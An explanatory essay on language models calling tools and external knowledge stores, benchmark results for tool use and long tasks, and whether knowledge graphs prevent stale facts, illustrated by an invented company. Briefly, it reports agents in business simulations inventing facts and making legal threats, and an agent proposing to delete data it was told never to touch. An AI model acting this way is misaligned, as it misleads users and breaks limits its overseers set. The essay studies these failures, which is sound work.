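# Language Models as Orchestrators of Tools and Knowledge Stores, and Whether Knowledge Graphs Cure Stale Knowledge

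## What the two questions mean

A large language model writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. It learns facts from the text it is trained on and learns no more once training ends. Developers therefore connect models to outside software such as search engines, databases and calendars. A model works as an orchestrator when it chooses which of these systems to call, and in what order, and combines what they return. The first question is how well a model can direct many systems and still give one consistent account. The second is whether a knowledge graph, which stores facts as labelled links between named things, keeps the model's answers from going out of date.

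### The Norvik case

Norvik is an invented company. Ana Ruiz was its chief executive until 1 March 2026, when Ben Osei took over. The system received a report of the change on 4 March. A user then asks for a briefing on Norvik for an upcoming meeting. To write it, the model needs a web search for recent news, a company database for the firm's officers and accounts, and the user's calendar for the meeting time and guest list.

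Suppose the three sources disagree. The search returns a magazine profile from last autumn that features Ruiz. The database lists Osei. The calendar entry, written in February, lists Ruiz as a guest. A good human assistant would build the briefing around Osei, note the change, and warn the user that her invitation may have gone to the wrong person.

The question about orchestration is whether a model can do the same. *Deep Research* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) surveys systems built for this sort of job. They plan their own queries, gather evidence from the web and other tools, revise their notes as they go and write a report that cites its sources. Unlike a simple lookup, such a report has to deal with conflicts among the sources. It is judged on coherence, which means that its statements should agree with one another, with the model's plan, with the record of what the model did and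 with what the tools returned.

A coherent briefing can still be wrong. If it names Ruiz on every page and never mentions Osei, it doesn't contradict itself, but the user walks into the meeting with the wrong name. Her briefing contains a stale fact, meaning a statement that is no longer true but still appears as current. A briefing might instead open with Osei's appointment and close with talking points for Ruiz, in which case the model had the right fact but didn't use it throughout. A test of orchestration is therefore a poor test of freshness, although one failure can cause the other. For example, a model that starts from the old name will search for "Ana Ruiz Norvik", and the search engine will return pages about Ana Ruiz.

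Whether a graph would help is a separate question. If the briefing correctly names Osei, the reason might be the web search, the database, or a model that finished training last week. The graph helped only if the same model, given the same facts in another form, would have got the name wrong more often.

### Where a name can come from

The name in the briefing has two possible origins, the model itself or something the model has just read.

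A model's weights are numbers that are set during training and stay fixed while people use the model. If the training text contained enough pages about Norvik under Ruiz, the model can state her name without looking anything up. This ability is called parametric memory. *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*, a tutorial by the AI company Anthropic on its Claude models, describes such recall as a by-product of learning to predict text. If the training text stops before March 2026, Osei's appointment is absent from the weights, and using the model will not add it.

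What the model has just read sits in its context window, the text it can take into account at one time. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares this to a "working memory" and distinguishes it from the training text. The window holds the user's request, the descriptions of the available tools, the results those tools return and the model's reply. The largest windows on Anthropic's current models hold a million tokens (words or pieces of words), which Anthropic estimates is about three copies of *Moby-Dick*. In the Norvik case, the old profile of Ruiz and the database entry for Osei are both in the window, and the model has to choose between them.

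The database entry reaches the context window through a tool call, a structured request from the model (here, for the officers of Norvik) that outside software carries out. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that "The model never runs anything on its own." OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same exchange, and both documents give access to data outside the training data as the reason for it. By default, the model also decides whether to make a call. That decision affects staleness as well as orchestration, because even a fully current database doesn't help the user if the model answers from parametric memory.

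An external store is a collection of facts or documents that the model can consult but that lies outside its weights. The company database, the calendar and a folder of news reports are all external stores. One common way to use them is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software fetches relevant text at answer time and places it in the context window, so that the model reads the report of 4 March before it writes a name. The term comes from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020), which paired a model of 400 million weights with a copy of Wikipedia cut into 21 million passages of about a hundred words each.

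A knowledge graph is an external store with a stricter form. It records each fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Norvik, chief executive, Ben Osei). *RDF 1.2 Concepts and Abstract Data Model* (2026), from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, defines a graph as a set of such triples. The triples connect when they share a subject or object. If another triple gives Osei a seat on a different firm's board, a program can follow the two triples through Osei from one company to the other.

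Finally, provenance is the recorded origin of a fact. For Osei's appointment, it includes the report of 4 March, its publisher and how it entered the store. W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013), a standard format for such records, describes them as crucial to deciding whether to trust information. The user faces that decision when the database and her own calendar disagree.

### Three claims that often pass for one

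Advocates of knowledge graphs as a cure for stale facts tend to make three claims together: that facts should be stored outside the model's weights, that they should be explicit dated records, and that those records should form a graph. For example, the system AriGraph organises past interactions into a graph. *Position* (2026), a paper on how graphs can help language models, describes this as "offloading long-term memory to the external knowledge graph". That description combines two decisions, to move the memory out of the model and to structure it as a graph, and an engineer could make either without the other. The same paper describes BriLLM, a model whose internal architecture is a kind of knowledge graph, with a node for each type of token.

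The case for keeping facts outside the weights is the oldest of the three and the least disputed. Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026) write in *To Memorize or to Retrieve* that knowledge in the weights makes "updates expensive and provenance difficult to trace", and Lewis and colleagues named the same two problems six years earlier. Hardly anyone wants to remove all knowledge from the weights. *Learning to Remember* (2026), a survey of memory mechanisms, says that memory inside the model is efficient to use but often less transparent and harder to edit safely. *Agentic Memory Management Is the Next Frontier of Information Retrieval* (2026) argues that some knowledge belongs in weights and some in text. For Norvik, the line is not hard to draw. Knowledge of what a chief executive does can stay in the weights for decades, but the system should not rely on the weights for the name of the current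 one.

Explicit dated records ask for more than a location outside the model. A store can sit outside the weights, accept updates without retraining, and still consist of long lists of numbers that no person can read. It can also hold readable prose that never states when it was true, like a web page that calls Ruiz "the current chief executive" and carries no date. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Knowledge-Centric AI*, set out what a proper record would contain. They write a unit of knowledge as

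κ = (c, f, C, π, ρ)

where c is the content, f the form in which the store keeps it, C the conditions under which it holds (including the period), π its provenance and ρ its status, for instance whether somebody observed it or a model inferred it. Without conditions, they argue, nobody can safely reuse a fact elsewhere, and without provenance nobody can audit, correct or retire it. They add that existing systems often leave both out.

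Form is one of the five items in that list, and Gao and colleagues do not limit it to graphs, writing that "No form dominates." By their rough ratings, text is poor for precise queries and for counting or ranking across many facts, but it tolerates noise well. Graphs with a fixed vocabulary allow precise queries and are moderately good at counting. Tables and databases do well at both, but like those graphs they handle noise badly. Gao and colleagues favour explicit knowledge of every kind, so their judgement that graphs are not the best form overall carries some weight.

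The shape of a graph doesn't supply the dates either. W3C calls its own graph model "atemporal" and describes a graph as a static snapshot. Dates can be added with further vocabulary, but without them, two triples, one naming Ruiz and one naming Osei, can sit in the same graph with nothing to mark which is current. An ordinary database table can handle dates without a graph. The documentation for PostgreSQL, a widely used database program, gives an example table in which each row has a range of dates and the key prevents overlapping ranges for the same item. An engineer who built Norvik's records that way could prevent anyone from entering two chief executives for the same day.

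The claim for graphs therefore needs its own argument. *Graph-based Agent Memory* (2026) surveys memory for agents, which are models that work through long tasks in many steps. It argues for graphs on the grounds that they can model how things depend on one another, organise information in levels and support efficient retrieval. In the Norvik briefing, for example, the user might want to know whether any of Norvik's suppliers has a director who once worked with Osei. No single document contains the answer. A graph already contains the chain of links needed to find it, while someone reading separate articles would have to piece that chain together.

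*Memanto* (2026) disputes what it calls "the prevailing industry consensus that knowledge graphs are necessary" for good agent memory. The paper argues that whoever builds a graph must decide which relations to record before anybody has asked a question, and that whatever falls outside those relations is lost. A capable model given the raw passages can work out the connections when it needs them. The paper has an interest in this conclusion because it presents a rival memory system, but the objection does not depend on that. The two sides disagree about when to connect facts, and the answer may well depend on the question and the strength of the model.

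This limits what an experiment can prove. To show that a model's knowledge can change without retraining, Lewis and colleagues took 82 world leaders' posts whose holders had changed between December 2016 and December 2018. They asked "Who is {position}?" with a copy of Wikipedia from each date as the store. This is essentially the Norvik question. Success would be good evidence for keeping such facts outside the weights, but not for using a graph, because the store was plain text. The same limit applies to the experiments of Singh and colleagues, who trained models of several sizes and varied how much text went into training and how much into a searchable store of plain passages. Even a direct comparison can mislead, because if a graph with dates beats a folder of articles without them, the dates may be the reason. A fair test of the graph would give one model the same facts with the same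 dates, ask the same questions, and change only the form of the store.

### What would count as a fix

A cure for staleness has to do more than get Osei's name into the briefing. Four tests cover what a user could reasonably expect.

| Test | Question about Norvik | Answer that passes |
|---|---|---|
| The current answer is right | Who runs Norvik? | Ben Osei |
| The past answer is still available | Who ran Norvik in January 2026? | Ana Ruiz |
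| Unrelated facts are unharmed | Where is Norvik's head office? | The same place as before the update |
| The system can show its source | Where does Osei's name come from? | The report that arrived on 4 March |

The tests apply to the answer the user receives, not to the contents of the store behind it. If the model never retrieves the record of Osei's appointment, the answer fails even if the record is flawless.

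It is fair to test whether the system gives the current answer from 4 March, when the first report of Osei's appointment arrived. He already had the job on 2 March, but neither a graph nor any other store could have supplied his name before then. Errors in the three days before the report are due to late news, so only later errors, such as one on 5 March, are faults in the system.

The past answer is easy to overlook because the simplest way to correct the present one erases it. If someone replaces Ruiz's name with Osei's, the current answer is right, but the record of who held the office in January is gone. A user who needs to know who approved a contract that month will then get the wrong person. Replacing a copy of Wikipedia with a later one carries the same risk, since the earlier pages are lost and the former office-holder appears only if a later page mentions her.

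Damage to other facts is mainly a concern when engineers change a model's weights. *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) lists four things to check about facts stored in the weights: whether they are correct, where they are stored, whether an engineer can change them precisely, and how a change affects associated knowledge. A few associated facts should change too. Ruiz should be removed from a list of serving chief executives, for example, but the location of Norvik's head office should stay the same. An update can therefore fail by changing too many facts or too few. Updates to an external store can also damage other facts, as when a clean-up program deletes every record mentioning Ruiz, including those of her earlier career.

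To count as showing its source, the system needs a record that links the statement in the briefing to the document it came from. If that document turns out to be false, somebody can then find the statement and withdraw it. A printed citation isn't enough, because a model could produce Osei's name from its weights and then add the report of 4 March as a footnote, and the user couldn't tell this from an answer drawn from the report.

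## How a model chooses, calls and chains tools

To get Osei's name from the company database, the model reads descriptions of the available tools, picks one, writes a call, reads the result and decides whether to go on. An error at any of these steps can leave Ruiz's name in the briefing.

### The tool-calling loop

The loop begins when software places a description of each tool in the model's context window. The description gives the tool's name, a sentence or two on what it does, and the parameters it accepts, and says which of them are required. For Norvik, the database might offer a tool named `get_officers` that takes a company and, optionally, a role. For an in-house database, the description may be all the model knows about the tool. If it doesn't mention that the tool also covers former officers, the model is unlikely to use the tool to find one.

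The model then selects a tool and fills in its parameters. It writes the call in a fixed format, because a program has to read it:

```json
{"tool": "get_officers",
 "arguments": {"company": "Norvik", "role": "chief executive"}}
```

Software outside the model checks the call against the description. A missing company name, or a number where the tool expects text, usually produces an error message, which the model can read and act on. If the call is valid, the software runs it and adds the result to the context window:

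```json
{"name": "Ben Osei", "start_date": "2026-03-01"}
```

With this in view, the model either writes another call, perhaps to the calendar, or writes its answer. It stops when it treats the job as done or reaches a limit the developer has set. *LiveMCP-101* (Yin, Shen and colleagues, 2025), a test of 101 tasks on live services, allowed 30 rounds of the loop, although its longest worked solution needed only 15 calls. Models solved more tasks as the limit rose from 15 rounds to about 25, but hardly any more after that. They used the spare rounds to recover from mistakes or to repeat themselves.

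### MCP and the search for tools

Without a common format, every pairing of an application and a tool needs its own connector, so five applications and forty tools could need 200. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, cuts this to 45 pieces of software: one for each application and one, called an MCP server, for each tool or family of tools. According to *MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Hertzberg and colleagues, 2026), the protocol standardises how an application discovers servers, lists their tools, passes parameters of the declared types and receives results. The messages follow JSON-RPC, an older format for requests between programs.

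MCP specifies the format of the exchange, but the model and the server determine its content. A server can still return Ruiz's name in a valid message, and a model can still send a valid call to the wrong tool.

When tools are easy to connect, models also tend to be given more of them, and each tool's description takes up room in the context window. Yin and colleagues limited each task to 15 servers, which together had 76 to 125 tools, partly because some model interfaces accepted no more than 128 tools per request. As they increased the number of servers from 6 to 15, weaker models tended to solve fewer tasks, while the performance of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 held steady.

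A company with thousands of tools can't show them all to the model at once. Developers therefore provide a tool for searching the others. The model describes what it needs, and software returns a short list of matching tool descriptions. The question about Norvik's chief executive now takes two searches, the first for a tool and the second for the fact. If the first returns a news search but not the company database, the model may answer from the old magazine profile because the better source wasn't on its list.

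### One call, a program or a team

In 2022 Shunyu Yao and colleagues proposed ReAct, short for "reasoning and acting". The model writes a note on what to do next, makes a call, reads the result and writes another note. After the database returns Osei's name, for example, the model might write that the calendar still lists Ruiz and that the next step is to check when the change took place. The notes let the model revise its plan as results arrive. In 2025 Yin and colleagues still used ReAct for every model they tested, although many newer models reason between calls without special instructions.

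Calling tools one at a time is slow for repetitive work. Suppose the user wants to know whether any of Norvik's forty suppliers has changed its chief executive this year. The model could make forty calls and read forty results, or write a short program that queries the database for each supplier and prints only the changes. The program takes fewer rounds and less space in the context window. However, the individual results no longer enter that window, so a supplier record that is three years old will go undetected unless the model wrote the program to check for old records.

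In a third arrangement, a lead model divides the job, gives each part to another model with its own context window, and combines their reports. One might research the company while another reads the calendar. This keeps each window short, but the lead model receives only what the others pass on. If the research model reports that Ruiz runs Norvik but omits the date of the profile it read, the lead model can't detect that the information is old. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue in *PlanBench-XL* that such designs mostly help to divide tasks and select tools, but leave open the harder problem of finding out what information is missing and changing plan when a route fails.

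### Success rates on real servers

The fullest evidence on how often models complete the loop comes from MCP-Atlas, a benchmark that the data company Scale AI built from 36 real MCP servers with 220 tools. Each of its 1,000 human-written tasks takes three to six tool calls, usually across more than one server. In about a third of the tasks, the right next call depends on what an earlier one returned. Each task gives the model a request that avoids naming the tools, along with 10 to 25 tools to choose from. These include 5 to 10 plausible decoys, mostly from the same servers as the tools it needs.

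In one task, the user asked for the abstract of a 2024 paper on advertising controls, and for the start date and locality of their own most engaging campaign. GLM-4.5 found the paper. It then looked for the campaign on a server that stores memories as a knowledge graph, found only records about a construction company, and told the user that the data wasn't there. The data was in a Notion database that GLM-4.5 could also have searched, so improving the graph would not have helped. GPT-5 searched the Notion database and reported that three campaigns had tied for most engaging.

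Scoring depends only on the final answer. The task's authors break the correct answer into separate factual claims, and a judging model gives each claim 1 if the answer has it right, 0.5 if partly right, and 0 if it is wrong or missing. The score, called coverage, is the average:

coverage = sum of claim scores ÷ number of claims

An answer passes if it scores 75% or more. GLM-4.5 got two claims out of five, or 40%, and failed. The steps a model takes aren't scored, so it can make a mistake early, recover and still pass. The judge also has a narrower job than in MCP-Bench, an earlier test with 104 tasks on 28 servers, where a model rates the answer as a whole. Bandi and colleagues object that such ratings can depend on how wordy an answer is. But on a sample of 100 tasks, their own judge agreed with the majority of three human raters only 78% of the time.

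A briefing can also pass with a serious error. If the Norvik briefing contained four claims and only the chief executive's name was wrong, it would score exactly 75% and pass. MCP-Atlas is also a weak guide to freshness because, by design, its questions have answers that don't change over time.

When the paper appeared in February 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 led with 62.3% of tasks passed, followed by Gemini 3 Pro with 54.1% and GPT-5 with 44.5%. Llama 4 Maverick came last among the 14 models listed in Scale AI's *Open Sourcing MCP Atlas*, with 0.8%.

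Scores have since risen a long way. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, published in June, reports a pass rate of 83.3%, the same figure as on Scale AI's leaderboard. The leaderboard now lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 87.2% and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 at 88.1%. Each figure has a margin of error of about ±2 points, so the order of those two could be due to chance. The leaderboard has no results for Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4.

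### Why scores from different harnesses don't compare

Some of that rise came from a change in the test. A benchmark score depends on the model and on its harness, the software that supplies the tools, sets the limits and grades the answers. In April 2026 Scale AI upgraded the judge, added retries for tools that failed temporarily, and replaced the limit of 20 turns with a limit of 100 tool calls. It then scored the listed models again. Gemini 3 Pro rose from 54.1% to 70.3% and Claude Opus 4.5 from 62.3% to 69.8%, which erased Claude's eight-point lead.

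The harness's turn limit can favour models that make several calls in a turn over models that make one and wait. With 20 turns, a model that makes five calls at a time can make 100, while a model that makes one at a time can make only 20. A limit on total calls would allow both the same number. Under the new rules, the best score has risen from about 70% for the models of late 2025 to 88%. Comparing 62.3% with 88.1% would overstate the models' improvement, because part of the difference comes from Scale's repairs.

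Scores also depend on which tasks are used. Scale has published 500 of the tasks and keeps the other 500 private to stop developers from tuning their models to them. GPT-5.4 passes 75.4% of the public tasks but 70.6% of the full set. Most models on the leaderboard also score higher on the public tasks, either because those tasks are a little easier or because the models have seen some of them. LLM Reference's *MCP-Atlas*, a page that gathers scores from many sources, lists Kimi K3 at 84.2%, which Moonshot, the model's maker, got on the public tasks with a different judge. Scale's own figure is 82.3%. This two-point difference is as large as many of the gaps between rival models.

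### Tasks that change something

The tasks in MCP-Atlas only require models to look things up. To correct the guest list for the Norvik meeting, a model would have to change the calendar, and any mistake would stay there. *The Tool Decathlon* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), known as Toolathlon, tests this kind of work with 108 tasks across 32 applications and 604 tools. The tasks take around 20 turns on average. In one, the model must collect students' homework from an email inbox, run each program to see whether it works, and enter marks in the course software. If a student has submitted more than once, only the latest version counts.

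Li and colleagues fill the applications with realistic clutter, such as a course with dozens of students, and keep the instructions vague. For example, a request to update job candidates' records doesn't specify the format, so the model has to infer it from the existing entries. Each task has its own grading script, which checks the state the model left the software in. This is stricter than having a judge read the final answer, because a model can't pass by reporting work it didn't do.

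At publication, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest, at 38.6%, and the best model with public weights, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, scored 20.1%. In June 2026 Anthropic reported 61.7% for Claude Fable 5. Anthropic used its own harness, which gives Sonnet 4.5 a score of 41.0% instead of 38.6%, but this difference explains little of the improvement. Anthropic also found that roughly a quarter of the tasks are impossible to complete as published. If that is right, the highest achievable score is about 75%, and Fable 5 reached around four-fifths of it.

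Repeated attempts give a better idea of what a user would experience. Fable 5 tried each task three times. It succeeded at least once on 68.5% of the tasks and every time on 55.6%, so its results varied between attempts on about one task in eight.

### When tools are hard to find or stop working

PlanBench-XL also requires the model to search for its tools. Liu and colleagues built 1,665 simulated tools for a retail business and 327 tasks that use them. A typical tool takes a product and a store and returns whether the item is in stock. The model can't see the full collection. At each turn it can search for tools, call one it has already found, or give its answer. Each search returns at most 30 tools. The shortest solution to each task takes between five and nine calls, and the user's request doesn't list the intermediate steps.

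Of the ten models in the June 2026 paper, Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 77.1% of answers correct. DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached 63.1% and GPT-5.4 reached 51.9%, while two small models solved nothing. These figures are a generation or so old, but comparing them with MCP-Atlas still shows that doing well on one test didn't guarantee doing well on the other. Gemini 3.5 Flash beats Gemini 3.1 Pro on Scale's leaderboard, by 83.6% to 78.2%, but trails it by 25 points on PlanBench-XL. The settings differed, so the gap isn't exact. But Gemini 3.5 Flash spent about ten turns searching for every turn in which it called a tool, and still found slightly less useful information than Gemini 3.1 Pro, which took a third as many turns overall.

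The direction of the search seems to matter. A model can look for tools that accept the information it has, or for tools that produce the information it wants. Weaker models mostly started from what they had, and Llama-3.1-8B made over 16 such searches for each one that started from the goal. Across the ten models, those that made a larger share of their searches from the goal tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.80). Ten models is a small sample, and stronger models may simply be better at both choosing searches and answering correctly. But the pattern makes sense, because a tool that accepts "Norvik" could return its share price, address or news coverage, while few tools return the name of a chief executive.

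Liu and colleagues then made tools fail while the model was working. When a search would have returned a useful tool, their software sometimes substituted a faulty one. Some replacements gave an error message, and some did a related but different job, such as returning the status of an order instead of a refund. Others failed silently, returning a wrong value such as a refund status of "tuna". Every task could still be solved by at least one route. With a single route left, GPT-5.4 fell from 51.9% to around 30%, and to 11.4% when that route was the longest one.

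Silent failures did the most damage in all the models that Liu and colleagues compared on this point. The models often passed the bad value on to later calls, causing further errors. When a model was about to finish with a wrong answer, the researchers told it to keep exploring, up to five times, but most models gained less than five points.

An outdated database fails silently. It returns a well-formed answer with no error message, and the answer can be believable. "Ana Ruiz" is more plausible as a chief executive's name than "tuna" is as a refund status. PlanBench-XL doesn't include such believable errors, so its results may well understate the problem for stale facts. However, a language model generated the benchmark's tools and data, and real businesses don't replace tools on purpose to obstruct a search. The drop to 11.4% is therefore best read as a stress-test result, and everyday failure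 rates should be lower.

### Which step breaks most often

Most failures happen before any result returns, when the model makes no call or makes one with the wrong content. Yin and colleagues read the records of failed runs and sorted the errors into seven types, shown here with examples from the Norvik case.

| Type of failure | What it would look like for Norvik |
|---|---|
| Ignored requirement | The model never checks the calendar |
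| Overconfident self-solving | It names Ruiz from its weights and skips the database |
| Unproductive thinking | It keeps planning a database query and never sends one |
| Wrong tool | It looks for the chief executive with a share-price tool |
| Malformed parameters | It leaves out the compulsory company name |
| Wrong parameter content | It asks for the officers of another firm called Norvik |
| Misread output | The database returns Osei, but the model copies the line for Ruiz |

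Wrong parameter content was the most common error. Strong models made it at rates of 16 to 25%, and GPT-4.1-mini at over 40%. It is hard to catch automatically because the call is valid. For example, a query about the wrong Norvik returns a real chief executive. The best models had almost stopped making malformed calls, but Llama-3.3-70B still made them at a rate of about 48%, perhaps because it was trained before MCP became widespread.

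The live services return answers that change, so Yin and colleagues graded these runs against fresh results rather than a fixed answer key. Each time they tested a model, a second model followed a checked plan on the same services at the same time, and a judge compared the two results. GPT-5 matched the reference on 58.4% of tasks overall, including 86.7% of the easy ones and 39.0% of the hard ones.

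In MCP-Atlas, the most common failure was calling no tool at all, which accounted for 36.0% of failed tasks on average. Stopping before the task was finished accounted for 25.8%, and incorrect parameters for 14.2%. Errors in the final write-up after the right calls made up only 8.5%, and faulty reasoning about the results 4.5%. Parameters caused more problems in finance and coding, where a tool may require a particular date format or stock symbol.

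These shares are only a rough guide. Bandi and colleagues describe choosing the wrong tool as the most common error in tool use, but their detailed breakdown doesn't include it as a category. A model also sorted the failures, and it again agreed with human raters 78% of the time. The averages include many weak models, and the types of failure change as models improve. Errors in using tools made up 68.5% of failures for Gemini 2.5 Flash but 47.5% for Claude Opus 4.5, while stopping early and other misunderstandings of the task rose from 22.5% to 36.0%. If that trend has continued, unfinished work will make up a larger share of failures among the models at the top of the leaderboard.

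PlanBench-XL helps to separate a poor search for tools from a poor choice among the tools found. Liu and colleagues found that in 78% of the calls in failed runs that brought the model no closer to an answer, it had already found at least one tool that would have helped. The model tended to pick a tool from its latest searches, even though the useful one had often turned up earlier. Better tool search would not have prevented most of these errors, because the right tool was already in the context window.

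## Whether a long run stays consistent

The tools that models failed to use in PlanBench-XL had often appeared many turns earlier. Models can also fail to use earlier facts, instructions and decisions, and a longer job gives them more chances to do so. Suppose the user asks for a report on Norvik and its forty suppliers instead of a briefing on Norvik alone, and wants the officers, accounts and recent news of each company. That could take several hundred tool calls, so the model might write the conclusion hundreds of calls after the query that returned Ben Osei's name.

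### Four parts of coherence

A model can manage one part of coherence while failing at another, and each part needs its own test.

| Part of coherence | How the Norvik report could fail | What a tester compares |
|---|---|---|
| Remembering the state it created | The model researches the first ten suppliers twice | What it takes to be finished, with the files it has saved |
| Keeping to the plan and constraints | The user asked for audited figures only, but supplier 31 has a newspaper's estimate | The finished work, with the instructions |
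| Not contradicting itself | Page 2 gives Osei as the current chief executive and page 40 gives Ruiz | Each statement, with all the others |
| Reporting what the tools returned | A database query failed, but the report gives a figure anyway | The report, with the log of tool calls |

A reader needs only the report itself to check it for contradictions, but the work grows quickly with length. A report with n factual statements contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs that could conflict, so 20 statements make 190 pairs and 200 make 19,900. Someone who checks each page on its own will miss a conflict between page 2 and page 40.

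A report can pass all four tests and still be false, like the briefing that named Ruiz throughout. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from database work in which a model builds a table early in a job and fails to leave out the deleted records. Every later figure draws on that table, so the figures are all too high but agree with one another, and comparing them would never expose the mistake.

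### One hundred steps at 99%

A simple calculation suggests that long runs should almost always go wrong. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and the steps are independent, the chance of n steps without an error is

P(no errors) = pⁿ

With p = 0.99 and n = 100, the chance of a run without errors is about 37%. With the same p, that chance falls below one half at step 69. To complete 100 steps without an error nine times out of ten, a model would need to get each step right about 99.9% of the time.

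The calculation is too pessimistic because it assumes that no errors are repaired. If the model notices and fixes a share r of its mistakes before they do harm, its error rate e falls to e(1 − r). A model that errs on 1% of steps but repairs half of its errors would finish 61% of its 100-step runs without an unrepaired error, or 90% if it repaired nine in ten. How many it can repair depends on what the errors look like. An error message usually prompts the model to try again, but a wrong value in the right format usually goes unnoticed, as the silent failures in PlanBench-XL did.

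The calculation also assumes that errors are independent, but early errors cause later ones. A model that looks up the wrong Norvik at step 3 will fetch the wrong accounts at step 10 and the wrong directors at step 20. This doesn't change the 37%, which is the chance of a run with no errors at all, because this run already had an error at step 3. It does increase the damage in the other 63% of runs, since a report on the wrong company has to be redone, whereas anyone can correct a single wrong figure.

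The 37% does fall if steps become harder as the run goes on. If the error rate climbs steadily from 1% to 3% by step 100, the chance of a clean run is about 13%. There is some evidence of such a climb. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers on agents' failures, describes tests in which web agents completed 40 to 50% of short tasks. When the same tasks were placed inside a longer history of interactions, success could fall below 10%, although the necessary information was still in the context window. The agents mostly lost track of the goal or repeated themselves.

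More long jobs finish without an error when the errors are concentrated in certain jobs. If half of a model's 100-step jobs are so easy that it never errs, and it errs on 2% of steps in the other half, the average step is still 99% reliable, but 57% of the jobs finish without an error. Claude Fable 5's failures on Toolathlon also fell mostly on particular tasks, though that result compares repeated attempts at a task instead of steps within one. If all its attempts had been independent and equally likely to fail, it would have passed all three attempts on about 23% of tasks, less than half the actual share.

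Models have become far better at long tasks. The research group METR rates tasks by how long a skilled person would need, and measures the length at which a model succeeds half the time. According to Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026), that length was about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 in 2022, 40 minutes for o1 in 2024 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. In METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that progress continues and has become harder to measure.

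A 50% success rate is still a low standard for a report that someone will act on. If failures arrived at a constant rate, a model that completes 12-hour tasks 50% of the time would reach 80% only on tasks of just under four hours, and 99% only on tasks of about ten minutes. Real failures don't arrive that evenly, so these figures only roughly indicate how much shorter tasks may need to be for a model to complete them reliably.

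### Where runs break as tasks get longer

Wang and colleagues built a benchmark called HORIZON to test the effect of task length directly. They define a task's length as the fewest actions needed to complete it. Buying headphones online, for example, has a length of 8, even if an agent takes 50 actions to do it. They made tasks longer in stages. They added required steps, such as extra permission checks or filters, to operating-system and database tasks. For web browsing and simulated robotics, they joined several separate tasks into one.

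Across more than 700 tasks and 3,100 runs, success rates held steady or declined gradually as tasks got longer, then dropped sharply. The drop came very early in web tasks and later in operating-system and database tasks, so there is no single number of steps at which agents fail. After the drop, the better model lost most of its lead in every setting except robotics.

If errors compounded at a constant rate with no repair, this decline would be steepest at the beginning and flatten out later. HORIZON's curves instead start out fairly flat and then drop sharply, as one would expect if agents coped with their mistakes up to a point and then couldn't. The two models that Wang and colleagues tested in every setting, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, date from 2025. Current models would fail later in a run, but we don't yet know whether they would fail as abruptly.

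Wang and colleagues sort the failures into seven types, two of which are about memory. In the first, information is no longer in the context window because the software cut or condensed it. In the second, which they call catastrophic forgetting, an instruction is still in the window but the model doesn't follow it. For example, a user says never to touch the payments part of a database, and much later the model proposes deleting an index there as part of a clean-up. A larger context window would help with the first type but not the second, because the instruction is already in the window.

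They conclude that planning and memory failures are the main failures in long tasks and that stronger models alone are unlikely to fix them. Their count supports the claim about planning better than the claim about memory. Both types of memory failure, together with false assumptions, made up 27.5% of the failures. The other 72.5% were planning mistakes, misread instructions, unnoticed changes in the surroundings and errors carried forward from earlier steps. A language model sorted the failures, and its labels agreed well with one human expert's on 40 runs (0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Two human experts agreed less well with each other (0.61), so the boundaries between the types are somewhat unclear.

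### A simulated year in business

Business simulations test coherence over hundreds of decisions. In Vending-Bench, which Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson introduced in early 2025, a model runs a simulated vending machine. *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports that every model in that first test fell into loops from which it rarely recovered. Some models invented facts or made legal threats. Feedback in Vending-Bench is quick, because a bad price lowers the next day's sales. He, Jain and colleagues wanted a test in which the consequences come later.

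In YC-Bench, a model runs a startup for a simulated year with eight employees and $200,000. It earns money by accepting contracts and finishing them on time. With about a third of the clients, the amount of work at least triples once the model accepts a contract, and the deadline becomes almost impossible to meet. These clients pay well and aren't labeled, so the model has to identify them from the pattern of its failed contracts.

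The model must do this with a context window that holds only the last 20 turns. Older information survives only if the model has written it in a scratchpad, a page of notes that the software shows the model again at every turn.

He et al. ran 12 models three times each. Claude Opus 4.6 finished with $1.27 million on average and GLM-5 with $1.21 million, and GPT-5.4 also passed $1 million. Two more models made a profit, and the other seven lost money. Scratchpad use was the best single predictor of success. The top three models wrote between 2.7 and 10.6 notes per 100 turns, while eight of the other nine wrote fewer than one.

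Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the exception. It took more notes than GLM-5 but went bankrupt in two of its three runs. In one run it wrote down a correct formula for deciding whether a contract was feasible, along with a rule to do one task at a time. On the next turn it accepted four contracts without inspecting any of them. The test's standing instructions may partly explain this, since they told every model to run several tasks at once when possible. But Sonnet also stopped updating its notes, which became stale and still showed $152,000 when the company was $3,000 in debt.

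Grok 4.20 wrote accurate warnings but didn't act on them. With six days of money left, it accepted work from a client for whom it had never completed a contract. Even Opus, which rewrote its notes about 34 times per run and kept a list of clients to avoid, once took a job from a client on the list.

All this makes it doubtful that the scratchpad explains the winners' success. The link is a correlation across 12 models, and a stronger model may simply take better notes and also run a better business. To find out whether the notes themselves help, someone would have to take the scratchpad away from a model that uses it well. He et al. tested a different change, letting four of the models see 30, 40 or 50 past turns instead of 20. Three did best with 30 and GPT-5.4 did best with 20, and all four got worse when shown more than that. Three runs per setting are too few for exact figures, but more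 history alone did not consistently improve results.

### What notes, summaries and files lose

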